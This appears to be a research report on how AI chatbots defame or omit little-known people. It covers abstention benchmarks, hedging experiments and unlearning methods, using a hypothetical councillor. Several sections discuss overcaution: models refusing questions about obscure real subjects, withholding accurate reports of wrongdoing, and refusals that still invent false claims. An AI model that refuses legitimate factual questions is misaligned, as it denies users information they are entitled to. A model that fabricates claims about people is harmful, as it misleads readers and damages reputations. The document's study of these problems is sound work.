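A newer model can be less cautious than an older one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A developer might reasonably accept that trade for general knowledge, but it could be bad for people with few web mentions if the extra right answers are mostly about well-documented subjects and the extra errors mostly about obscure ones.

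### Equal coverage, different error rates

*KGHaluBench*, a February 2026 benchmark by Robertson, Liang and colleagues, reports how often models decline to answer. The researchers tested 25 models on people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each question called for about 200 words and three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. An automated checker sorted the replies into refusals, replies that broadly matched the subject's Wikipedia description, and replies that did not. It then checked the three details in the replies that matched.

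Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the subject for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% and gave a mismatched description for 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and gave a mismatched description for 58.7%. Excluding refusals, the gap in mismatches is narrower, at 43.6% of Llama's answers and 60.2% of Gemma's.

By declining to answer, Llama clearly spared some subjects a false description, but the comparison doesn't show that training Gemma to decline more would work as well. The shares of matches, mismatches and declined answers must add up to 100%, so if two models match equally often, the one that declines more must have fewer mismatches. A retrained Gemma might also start declining questions it now gets right. Even in the replies counted as matches, about half of the specific details were wrong for both models.

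The shares below, for these two models and four others, follow from the benchmark's published rates.

| Model | Declined | Mismatched description | Matched the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% | 83% |

GPT-5 mini matched far fewer subjects than GPT-5 but gave fewer mismatched descriptions, because it declined half the questions. So a model that correctly describes fewer people can still be about as safe for the people it describes. GPT-oss-20B declined even more often, yet half of the answers it gave were mismatches. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it refuses the right questions.

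A benchmark can also give too much credit for refusals. Robertson and colleagues give one point out of three for declining, so a model that declined everything would get about 33%. Six of the 25 models scored lower than that, though their scores include an adjustment for difficulty. Robertson and colleagues worry about excessive refusal and recommend that models that decline tell the user where to find reliable information. For the councillor, that could be a link to the council's list of members.

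### Refusals that contain false claims

A reply can count as a refusal and still include something false. For *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026), Jung and Gonen invented more than 60,000 things, such as a holiday called the "Octave of Florian". They made the names by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Any information a model gives about these things is made up. The invented things did not include people, so the results may not apply exactly to people with few web mentions.

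Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer. Of these, 23 still made specific claims about something related, and 11 of the 64 (17.2%) contained a claim that was false or about something that doesn't exist. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 10% and 28%.

When declining to answer, models sometimes treated the name as a typing error and offered information about something similar. If the name is a person's, that could shift the harm to somebody else. A chatbot might say that it has no record of a councillor going bankrupt, then add that the user may be thinking of another politician who did. If the second statement is false, the reply has defamed the other politician.

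The wording of the question also made a big difference. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-20B failed to abstain about 5% of the time when users asked whether an invented event, place or work existed, but 80% of the time when they asked where it was or where it took place. Asking "When did the councillor go bankrupt?" may therefore be much riskier than asking "Has the councillor ever gone bankrupt?"

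More capable models did not reliably decline to answer more often. Within the Qwen 3 family, models generally got better at declining up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version was much worse. Two models trained to reason before answering also invented information more often than most of the others. But GPT-oss-20B did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

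### What refusing costs

A model that declines to describe invented things often declines to describe obscure real ones too. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer about invented things with how often they declined to answer about real things that appeared no more than 15 times in the text collection. The correlation between the two rates was 0.76, compared with 0.32 between the rates for invented and common things. Some of the models that were best at rejecting inventions also declined more questions about common, real subjects. The councillor, with five pages, would count as rare, so a cautious model might refuse to give even her party.

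The loss is more serious when the withheld information is about real wrongdoing. Suppose a chatbot has accusations against 100 people, each with 95% confidence, and that confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 99%, it would withhold all of them, which would protect five innocent people but also hide the wrongdoing of 95 others. Residents have a strong interest in knowing whether a councillor has stolen from a charity, and only one local reporter may have written about it.

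Refusals also affect some people more than others. A sitting mayor has years of press coverage, while a first-time challenger may have a party biography and little else. If a chatbot describes only people it has plenty of information about, voters will get a summary of the mayor and "I don't know" about the challenger. Li and Shi found national and gender gaps in what models recall, and refusals would turn these into gaps in who gets described at all. Jung and Gonen add that searches in languages other than English may find too little about things that do exist, which could lead to more refusals in those languages.

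The wording of a refusal also matters. "I can't discuss the allegations against her" implies that allegations exist. The chatbot can avoid implying this by saying "I don't have reliable information about her", provided it gives the same reply whether or not the question mentions a scandal.

A refusal protects a person only from the chatbot that refuses. Li and Shi found that some models always produce a biography, so a user who gets no answer from one chatbot can try another. Because users can switch, companies also have a commercial reason not to offer the most cautious chatbot.

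### When the false claim is on a web page

Web search can help a chatbot decline more reliably when it would otherwise invent something. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search were often better at declining questions about things that don't exist, probably because the search found nothing. A search for the councillor's bankruptcy would find no report of one, but a search for the resignation finds the faulty article.

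Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a filter that blocks answers with too little support. It averages three scores between 0 and 1: how far repeated answers agree, how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and how many of its words appear in the supplied text. If the average is below 0.45, the filter replaces the answer with a refusal. These made-up scores show how it would treat three claims about the councillor:

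| Claim | Repeated answers agree | Stable when reworded | Words found in the text | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bankruptcy, different each time | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | Blocked |
| Invented bankruptcy, same each time | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Shown |
| Resignation, from the faulty article | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | Shown |

The false resignation gets the best score of the three because it is consistent and has a source, which is what the filter measures. Something similar happened in Hintsanen's experiment, where ten of the questions had two sources that contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the filter let an answer through in seven of the ten. The models had consistently followed one source, which made the answer look well supported.

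Telling the same two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. They declined all ten contradictory questions, but they also declined one of the ten questions that the supplied text did answer. All three models in the study are old, and ten questions of each type is very few.

Even the instruction would probably not help the councillor, because no second source contradicts the article. In Hintsanen's experiment, a question with one source that states the answer counts as answerable, and a refusal counts as a mistake. Whether the councillor resigned would be such a question. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models seldom reject even a plainly untrustworthy source when it is the only one.

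A chatbot could still decline if its confidence accounted for how often local newspapers get such stories wrong. If the newspapers are right about 97% of the time, a 99% confidence threshold would keep the resignation out of the answer. It would also keep out every accurate accusation that rests on one local report.

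## Do hedges and disclaimers protect the person described?

Instead of leaving out an accusation that rests on one newspaper report, a chatbot could include it and signal doubt about it, which researchers call hedging. A hedge can take three forms:

- General warning: a notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes.
- Doubt about one claim: "I'm not sure, but she may have resigned over missing money."
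- Link: the claim, followed by a link to the newspaper article.

A hedge protects the councillor only if it appears more often on false claims than on true ones and leaves readers with a better opinion of her than the unhedged claim would. Models don't reliably hedge the right claims. Readers respond to hedges, but only slightly in most experiments.

### Does the doubt appear on the right claims?

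A general warning applies equally to every claim in an answer, and a link shows where a claim came from but not how likely it is to be true. Only a hedge on a specific claim can reflect how uncertain the model is about that claim, and such hedges often fail to do so.

According to a survey of research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models' confidence does not fall in proportion to their accuracy as subjects become less well known. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that models recommended were in Amazon's catalogue. For a Mistral model, the share in the catalogue fell from 52% for the most popular items to 28% for the least popular. For Claude, it fell from 50% to 40%. The models' stated confidence hardly changed. Filtering out low-confidence recommendations produced a median improvement of only 0.02 percentage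 points, and in 18 of 48 tests the remaining recommendations were worse than the full set.

Post-training may be partly to blame. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and the post-trained version of each 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers that a model had given an average probability of at least 95%. These near-certain errors were 10 to 35 times more common after post-training. For Qwen3-8B they rose from 50 to 1,768, but another comparison in the paper shows a rise from 92 to 924, so the exact multiple is uncertain. In one of the two question sets, near-certain errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. This fits the guess that half-recognised names are at greatest risk, although the councillor has no Wikipedia page.

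Huang and colleagues tested fairly small models and measured probabilities, which users don't normally see. Users see the model's wording, and the way a model expresses doubt greatly affects how often it sounds certain when it shouldn't. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to rate its confidence as a number. "I'm not sure" may therefore be more informative than a confidence score, at least for that model.

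But the same words can mean different things on different questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, as follows:

1. They told each model to use at most one phrase of doubt per sentence, such as "I think" or "it is likely".
2. They had the model answer each question several more times and measured how many of the new answers contradicted the original sentence. Fewer contradictions meant higher confidence.
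3. They averaged the confidence behind each phrase within one set of questions.
4. They checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same kind of question, and by 0.26 for a different kind. A user who has learned what "probably" means when GPT-5 answers science questions can't assume it means the same when the model describes a local politician. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases went with very similar levels of confidence, so its choice of phrase conveyed little.

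Models have difficulty putting a probability into words even when they are given the numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models 100 sampled probabilities for an event, such as a flood, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same numbers again. But they did not always pick a stronger phrase for a higher probability, and they were even worse at describing how uncertain the estimate was. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, but GPT-5.4 was among them.

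Better calibration would help with invented details that change from one answer to the next but, like Hintsanen's filter, would do little about the councillor's resignation. A chatbot that repeats the faulty article every time is confident by Liu and Cohan's measure, so a flat statement would accurately report its confidence. A chatbot could avoid this problem by describing the evidence instead of its confidence. To say "Only one newspaper reported this," it must count sources, and a reader can check the count.

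### How much do readers discount a hedged answer?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, half of the answers opened with doubt, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and generally for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

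People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 74.8% of the time when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. With general doubt, they agreed 77.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from no doubt. First-person doubt also raised the share of questions people got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. The table covers only the questions that the AI answered wrongly.

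| What people saw | Got the question right although the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| AI answers that never expressed doubt | 33% |
| An answer with general doubt | 48% |
| An answer with first-person doubt | 52% |
| No AI answer | 65% |

This is the most encouraging result for hedging, but about half of the people who read "I'm not sure" still gave the AI's wrong answer. People who saw no AI answer did better, and nearly all of them searched the web themselves. The numbers in the table come from an exploratory analysis, and the AI was wrong far more often than a real chatbot would be, which may have made people more suspicious.

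Doubt also made people less accurate on questions the AI got right. General doubt reduced their accuracy from 95% to 83%, and first-person doubt reduced it from 92% to 89%. If a councillor really had taken money from a charity, a hedge would lead some voters to dismiss an accurate report.

A larger and newer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, percentage or sentence. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no evidence that the gap depended on whether the answer was correct or on how the chatbot expressed its confidence.

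One of the study's low-confidence answers included the sentence "Not many sources list these same instructions", followed by advice to check elsewhere. This is similar to telling a resident that only one newspaper reported the resignation, so describing the evidence may not sway readers much more than a plain "low confidence" label.

The two experiments asked people to do different things, which may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer and could look for a better one, while Warren and colleagues' participants only rated a screenshot. The second group is probably more like a resident who asks a chatbot who the councillor is.

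People may also misunderstand what a chatbot's confidence means. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a chatbot reporting high confidence had already checked its answer. Under the second interpretation, a chatbot could report full confidence about the councillor's resignation because it had copied the newspaper accurately.

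Evidence conflicts on whether readers notice how much doubt a signal expresses. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI answers to searches on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Highlighting parts of an answer to show the AI's confidence made people trust it less, whether that confidence was high or low. But in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave numerical probabilities for 14 written phrases of doubt, and on average they gave higher numbers for the more confident ones. Even so, readers can understand that "may have" is weaker than "did" and still not give a councillor the benefit of the doubt.

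The evidence on general warnings is weaker. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer. Neither bold type nor a banner at the top significantly changed how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the overall average of 3.25, so these ratings don't measure influence well. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy. The study is too small to show that general warnings fail, or how often they backfire.

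### What does a link add?

A link can make a false claim more convincing. Li and Aral found that references increased people's trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them, and that invalid references had the same effect as valid ones. A reader who sees a link after the claim about the councillor may take it as proof without opening it.

Kim and colleagues found that people opened at least one of the links they saw for roughly a third of the questions, even though they were being paid to find the right answer. One participant reported assuming an answer was correct if a link's title agreed with it. The faulty article's headline would probably pass that test.

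*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly. A careful resident who opens the chatbot's link will see the mistake if it reversed the councillor's vote on the playing field, and will find nothing relevant if it invented a bankruptcy. But if the chatbot repeated the resignation, the resident will find a newspaper confirming it.

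### Why doubt may not save a reputation

These experiments measured whether people believed or trusted an answer. But the councillor's problem is what people think of her, and someone can doubt an accusation and still like the accused person less after hearing it.

In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested how innuendo in newspaper headlines affects readers' opinions of the person named. Some headlines accused a person of wrongdoing, some asked whether the person had done it, some denied it, and some were neutral. Questions harmed readers' opinions nearly as much as accusations did, and even denials did some harm compared with neutral headlines.

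Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed an explanation based on the rules of conversation. People expect a questioner to have a reason for asking, so they treat the question itself as a kind of evidence. A resident might likewise assume that a chatbot had a reason to mention missing money. Some readers may even take the hedge as legal caution, in which case they may not doubt the accusation at all. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid responsibility for mistakes.

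Naming a weak source may not help either. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, participants judged people more harshly after negative headlines about them than after neutral ones, and the effect was about the same for trusted and distrusted sources. So "one unconfirmed page says" might make a resident less sure that the councillor resigned without improving their opinion of her.

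A chatbot could go beyond expressing doubt and include the correction: "A newspaper reported that she resigned over missing money, but the charity says she stayed on." A false claim can still affect people's thinking after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) tested for this effect with mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Even after a correction, people rated falsely accused candidates lower than candidates who had not been accused, and the difference was still there up to two days later.

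In other experiments, people did revise their opinions. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found that a retracted allegation did not continue to affect people's stated opinions of the person. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three more experiments and got mixed results. One possible explanation is that a retracted claim lingers only when it fits what else people know about the person. Nothing in the councillor's other four pages suggests dishonesty, so a clear correction might work fairly well for her.

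People's stated opinions may not show all the damage. SPSP's *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article from a society of social psychologists, explains that deciding a rumour is false may not be enough to change an automatic reaction to the person. New information about the person can be more effective. For the councillor, that might be an accurate account of her votes and her work for the charity, which a chatbot can give only if somebody has published one.

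Warning people in advance also has limits. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who were given a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect relied less on retracted information, but it still influenced them somewhat. The warnings under chatbot answers, such as "AI can make mistakes", are far vaguer than that explanation.

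### Four ways to word the same false claim

Suppose a resident who has never heard about the missing money asks who the councillor is. The table shows what these findings predict for four possible answers.

| Wording | Effect on belief in the claim | Effect on opinion of her |
|---|---|---|
| "She resigned as a trustee over missing money." | Most readers believe it | Most harm |
| "She may have resigned as a trustee over missing money." | Somewhat fewer believe it | Slightly less harm, if innuendo works here as it does in headlines |
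| "One unconfirmed page says she resigned as a trustee over missing money." | Probably fewer believe it than the flat statement | Uncertain, possibly close to the flat statement |
| No mention of the resignation | No new false belief | No harm from this answer |

Only the top and bottom of this ranking are reasonably certain. None of these experiments compared "may have" with "one unconfirmed page says", and either could do more harm. Attributing the accusation to one unconfirmed page gives readers a specific reason to doubt it, but also tells them that somebody published it, which could make it seem more substantial. If the chatbot accurately calls the page "a local newspaper", the claim will probably sound even more credible.

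The ranking also depends on the question. If the resident asks, "Didn't she resign over missing money?", leaving out the claim would look evasive and wouldn't change what the resident already believes. It would be better to say that only one newspaper reported it and to include the charity's denial, if there is one. But if the resident only asks who she is, the same answer introduces an accusation the resident had never heard.

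All of these predictions are inferences, because none of the experiments described here measured how a hedged AI answer affects the reputation of a real or realistic person. The studies of AI answers used medical, gardening, physics and policy questions, and the studies of accusations used headlines or social media posts. Readers might discount a chatbot's "may have" more than a newspaper's because they know that chatbots make things up, or they might discount it less because they don't expect a chatbot to have a motive for gossip.

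Hedging could increase the total harm if it makes developers more willing to let a chatbot repeat accusations. Suppose a hedge reduces the harm to the councillor by a quarter each time somebody reads the claim. If the chatbot repeats the claim in 200 answers with a hedge, instead of 100 without one, the total harm is 50% higher.

Researchers could test this directly by inventing a councillor, giving each participant one of the four answers, and asking whether they would vote for her. They would need roughly 600 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Warren and colleagues found between high and low confidence. They should also ask again a few days later, because participants may remember the missing money but forget the "may have".

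## Can a false claim be removed from a trained model?

Hedging an accusation still leaves it in the answer, so a developer could instead try to remove it from the model. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Current methods can often stop a model from stating a memorised claim when a user asks about it directly. But traces of the claim often stay in the weights, and some methods cause the model to invent a replacement. Unlearning also doesn't affect claims that a chatbot finds by searching the web, and a web search is the most likely way for the councillor's supposed resignation to reach a resident.

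### A model that never read the article

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. They defend a strict definition, under which unlearning succeeds when the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Researchers have to choose how to measure the difference and how much of it to tolerate.

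Unlearning can succeed by this definition without removing the false claim about the councillor. If a blog's rewritten version of the story stays in the training data, a model trained without the newspaper article may still say that she resigned. The developer would have to find every version of the story, including those that share no sentences with the original.

Retraining from scratch meets the definition exactly, but it is often prohibitively expensive, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). The developer has to discard the old model and all the computing that went into it. Thousands of people might request removals, although a developer could handle many requests in one run. Some techniques reduce the amount of retraining, but developers have to build them in before training starts, so they can't help with a model already trained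 without them.

A cheaper option is to leave the faulty article out of the next model's training data or replace it with a corrected version. This would not fix the current model for people still using it.

### Three ways to change the weights

Most unlearning methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as a sum of two losses, which the extra training makes as small as possible:

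total loss = average forget loss + α × average retain loss

The forget loss comes from the material to forget, such as questions about the resignation. The retain loss comes from other material, such as questions about other councillors, and rises if the model gets worse at those. The number α sets how much the retain loss counts.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training lowers the loss for an answer, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If the model gives "she resigned" a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.7, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the loss, so training lowers the probability instead. But the formula doesn't specify what the model should output in its place, and −ln p has no upper limit, so training can continue until the model produces nonsense. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*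 (2025), a model repeated the word "always" over and over, even when asked about somebody it was supposed to remember. A later variant of gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, pushes less hard as the probability falls.

Training the model to answer "I don't know" gives it a replacement answer. The developer pairs each question about the resignation with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs in the ordinary way. This is much like the refusal tuning that developers use to reduce guessing, except that the developer chooses which facts it covers, whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

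Editing changes a stored association directly. ROME, an early method, treats part of the model as a memory that takes in a subject and returns a fact, and slightly alters the weights there so that it returns a different one. The new fact could be the truth, for example that the councillor stayed on as a trustee. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits that replace the fact with a refusal. It compared editing with other ways of making Llama2-7B forget the answers to 40 factual questions. The scores show roughly what share of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's answer.

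| Method | Questions to forget (lower is better) | Other questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| AlphaEdit (newer editing method) | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WISE (newer editing method) | 0.28 | 0.76 |

Gradient ascent and ROME look perfect in the first column only because they broke the model. The two newer editing methods did well on this test, but AlphaEdit did much worse on facts the model had learned during fine-tuning about invented contracts. After AlphaEdit, the model scored only 0.25 on questions about the contract facts it should have retained, compared with 0.80 after gradient ascent with a retain loss.

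### TOFU and the invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had someone like the councillor in mind, a private person whom only one Wikipedia article mentions. They used invented authors so that they could control everything a model had read about them:

1. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, covering details such as birthplace, awards and parents' jobs.
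2. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all of the questions and answers.
3. They trained reference models in the same way but left out 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.
4. They used four unlearning methods to make the full models forget those same authors.
5. For each question about a forgotten author, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one. They then ran a statistical test to see whether these ratios differed between the unlearned model and the reference model.

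The test gives a p-value, which the researchers call forget quality. If it is above 0.05, the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. When the task was to forget two authors, none of the methods reached 0.05. With 10 or 20 authors, some did, but the resulting models had become useless for other questions.

Later methods have improved on these results. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors. Forgetting 20 authors also does much less damage now. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) scored 77 out of 100 for forgetting and 72 for usefulness on other questions, compared with 2 and 54 for a version of gradient ascent. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) reported that adding its procedure to existing methods raised their average scores for forgetting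 and retaining from about 0.75 to about 0.90. These papers measure forgetting differently, so their numbers don't show which method is best.

A lower score isn't always better, either. The reference models in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *Replay What Matters* (2026) were never trained on the forgotten authors, yet their answers had a word overlap of about 0.4 with the correct ones, perhaps because answers tend to repeat words from the question. A model that scores zero has therefore learned to avoid the subject, which is different from never having been trained on it. Yoon and colleagues complain that several papers using TOFU leave out the reference model and count low overlap as success.

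TOFU also differs from the councillor's case because its models had learned about the authors thoroughly. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 for word overlap before unlearning, while a real model has probably retained almost nothing about her. TOFU's task was also to forget everything about a person, whereas she wants a model to forget one false claim and keep her party, her votes and her work for the charity. Maini and colleagues left that kind of forgetting for future research.

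### RWKU and the famous

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 of the world's most famous people, whom models already knew about. The researchers assumed that the developer no longer had the relevant training data, so they had the model write about each person and used that text as the material to forget. They also tested whether the model kept related facts. A model made to forget Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to say who played Jack Torrance in the film.

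The table gives word-overlap scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over 100 people.

| Method | Facts about the person (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 91 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 13 | 56 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26 | 73 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 33 | 67 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 79 |

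The average score for "I don't know" training hides a large difference between test formats. The score was 13 when the researchers asked the model questions but 73 when they gave it a sentence with a blank to fill in. The model had learned to refuse questions but could still supply most of the facts.

Two years later, the trade-off between forgetting and keeping related facts remained. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the score for facts about the person from 0.68 to 0.33, but the score for related facts also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. *ShadowBench* (2026) tried to make a model forget Elon Musk. Overlap with the original text fell sharply almost immediately, but the model could still identify Musk from indirect questions until its general abilities broke down.

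Famous people are a poor stand-in for the councillor because of how the method used by Li, Zhang and colleagues works. The person making the request needs to supply only a name or a short description. The developer then questions the model repeatedly and treats the claims that recur as the model's memory of that person. The researchers note that this is harder for TOFU's invented authors, because the model's memory of them is sparse. For the councillor, the model might produce only false claims. If most of its answers included the same invented bankruptcy, the method would count that as a strong memory, because it doesn't check whether the recovered facts are true.

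### Are rare facts easier to forget?

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether the number of times a model sees a fact in training affects unlearning. They trained four small GPT-2 models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with one group's biographies appearing ten times as often as another's. They then applied unlearning to one kind of detail at a time, such as where people worked.

After gradient ascent, the smallest model's score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. When the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and had it continue, its score for completing the employer fell about 20 percentage points further for the group with fewer exposures, so the model had forgotten those employers more completely. Larger models were better at suppressing answers to questions while keeping the same details available in biographies. "I don't know" training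 barely affected the biographies, where scores stayed at or above 98%.

The researchers found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, using real facts about capital cities, book authors and other subjects. The frequent facts had at least 100 times as many exposures as the rare ones. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent fact in its answers, it could still identify the right answer in a true-or-false test.

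This is less encouraging for people with few mentions than it seems, because even the "rare" biographies in the experiment with invented people had around 100 exposures. The models were trained on the whole collection about 100 times. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, that many exposures was enough for models to recall about 80% of facts. The finding therefore applies best to someone whose false story has spread to dozens of pages, and much less to the councillor, whose story has appeared once.

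Unlearning could also harm a person whom many pages accuse and only one page clears. The correction would be the rarer claim, and so easier to erase than the accusation. Careless unlearning of everything about the resignation might remove the correction and leave the accusation. Krishnan and colleagues did not test contradictory claims, so this is only a possibility.

### Forgotten facts can come back

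If a method only suppresses a fact, later changes to the model may restore it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 models from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for comparing unlearning methods. The models had unlearned TOFU authors by eight methods. The researchers asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them. When a model didn't give the name, they checked whether the name was still prominent in the model's internal activity. In 85% of the models, it was more prominent than in a model that had never seen the author.

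The unlearning method made a large difference to how accessible the name remained. Models trained towards "I don't know" typically kept it as accessible as before unlearning, while negative preference optimisation typically reduced it to about the level in the model that had never seen the author. The researchers then trained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with more internal traces generally recovered the other authors faster, although the traces didn't predict which facts would return. A model trained to hide the traces scored better on the check but then recovered more.

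Compression can also undo unlearning. Developers often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and the rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. Further training and compression are both routine, so a false claim could return by accident. A developer who promised the councillor that the false resignation claim was gone from a model would have to test for it again after every update.

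Paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language can also bring back supposedly forgotten material, according to several studies cited by Yoon and colleagues. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) suggests that this happens because facts are connected, so a question about one can reactivate another. A resident who asks about the charity's missing money might therefore still get the councillor's name.

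### Damage to other people

Making a model forget one person can change what it says about others. In the TOFU experiments, one method reduced the model's accuracy most on other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes a model for images and text that correctly said a certain person lived in Munich before unlearning. The model was not supposed to forget that person, but after unlearning it placed them in Zurich, Toronto or Malmö, depending on the method.

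*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a likely explanation. The forget loss penalises every word in the material to be forgotten, including words unrelated to the target. The faulty article about the councillor also names the charity and probably other trustees, so unlearning it could damage what the model has learned about them.

None of these studies tested how unlearning affects namesakes. A model that learns to refuse questions about the councillor might also refuse questions about another woman with the same name. Or it might forget the councillor and retain the other woman's fraud conviction as its main association with the name. In that case, unlearning could make the model more likely to conflate the two women.

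### What do models say about the person afterwards?

Most tests measure whether the model still gives the old answer, but not what it says instead. Jin and colleagues looked at examples and found that training a model to say "I don't know", or instructing it to act as if it had forgotten, usually led to refusals. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and training the model to prefer made-up descriptions tended to produce wrong answers about the person. The last method also cut the model's score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 25.8.

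A low score on RWKU doesn't show which of these has happened. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) used four rewards to train a model to forget people. All four lowered the RWKU score, but the model's behaviour ranged from giving broad answers that revealed little to refusing almost everything.

Examples from 2026 show that models still commonly invent details to replace what they were made to forget. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes models that attached biographical details to the wrong parent or made up a book title. According to the paper, a model links a subject to a fact through a relation, such as "wrote". Steering the model away from the fact leaves the subject and relation in place, so the model completes the sentence with something plausible. If a model forgot why the councillor supposedly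 left the charity but not that she left, it might supply another reason, which could be just as damaging.

Some methods produce false details on purpose. *LEMUR* (2026) replaces private facts with believable wrong ones. For example, its model described an environmental engineer as a geologist. This may protect someone's privacy, but it is a poor remedy for a person who objects to the false claims a model generates about them.

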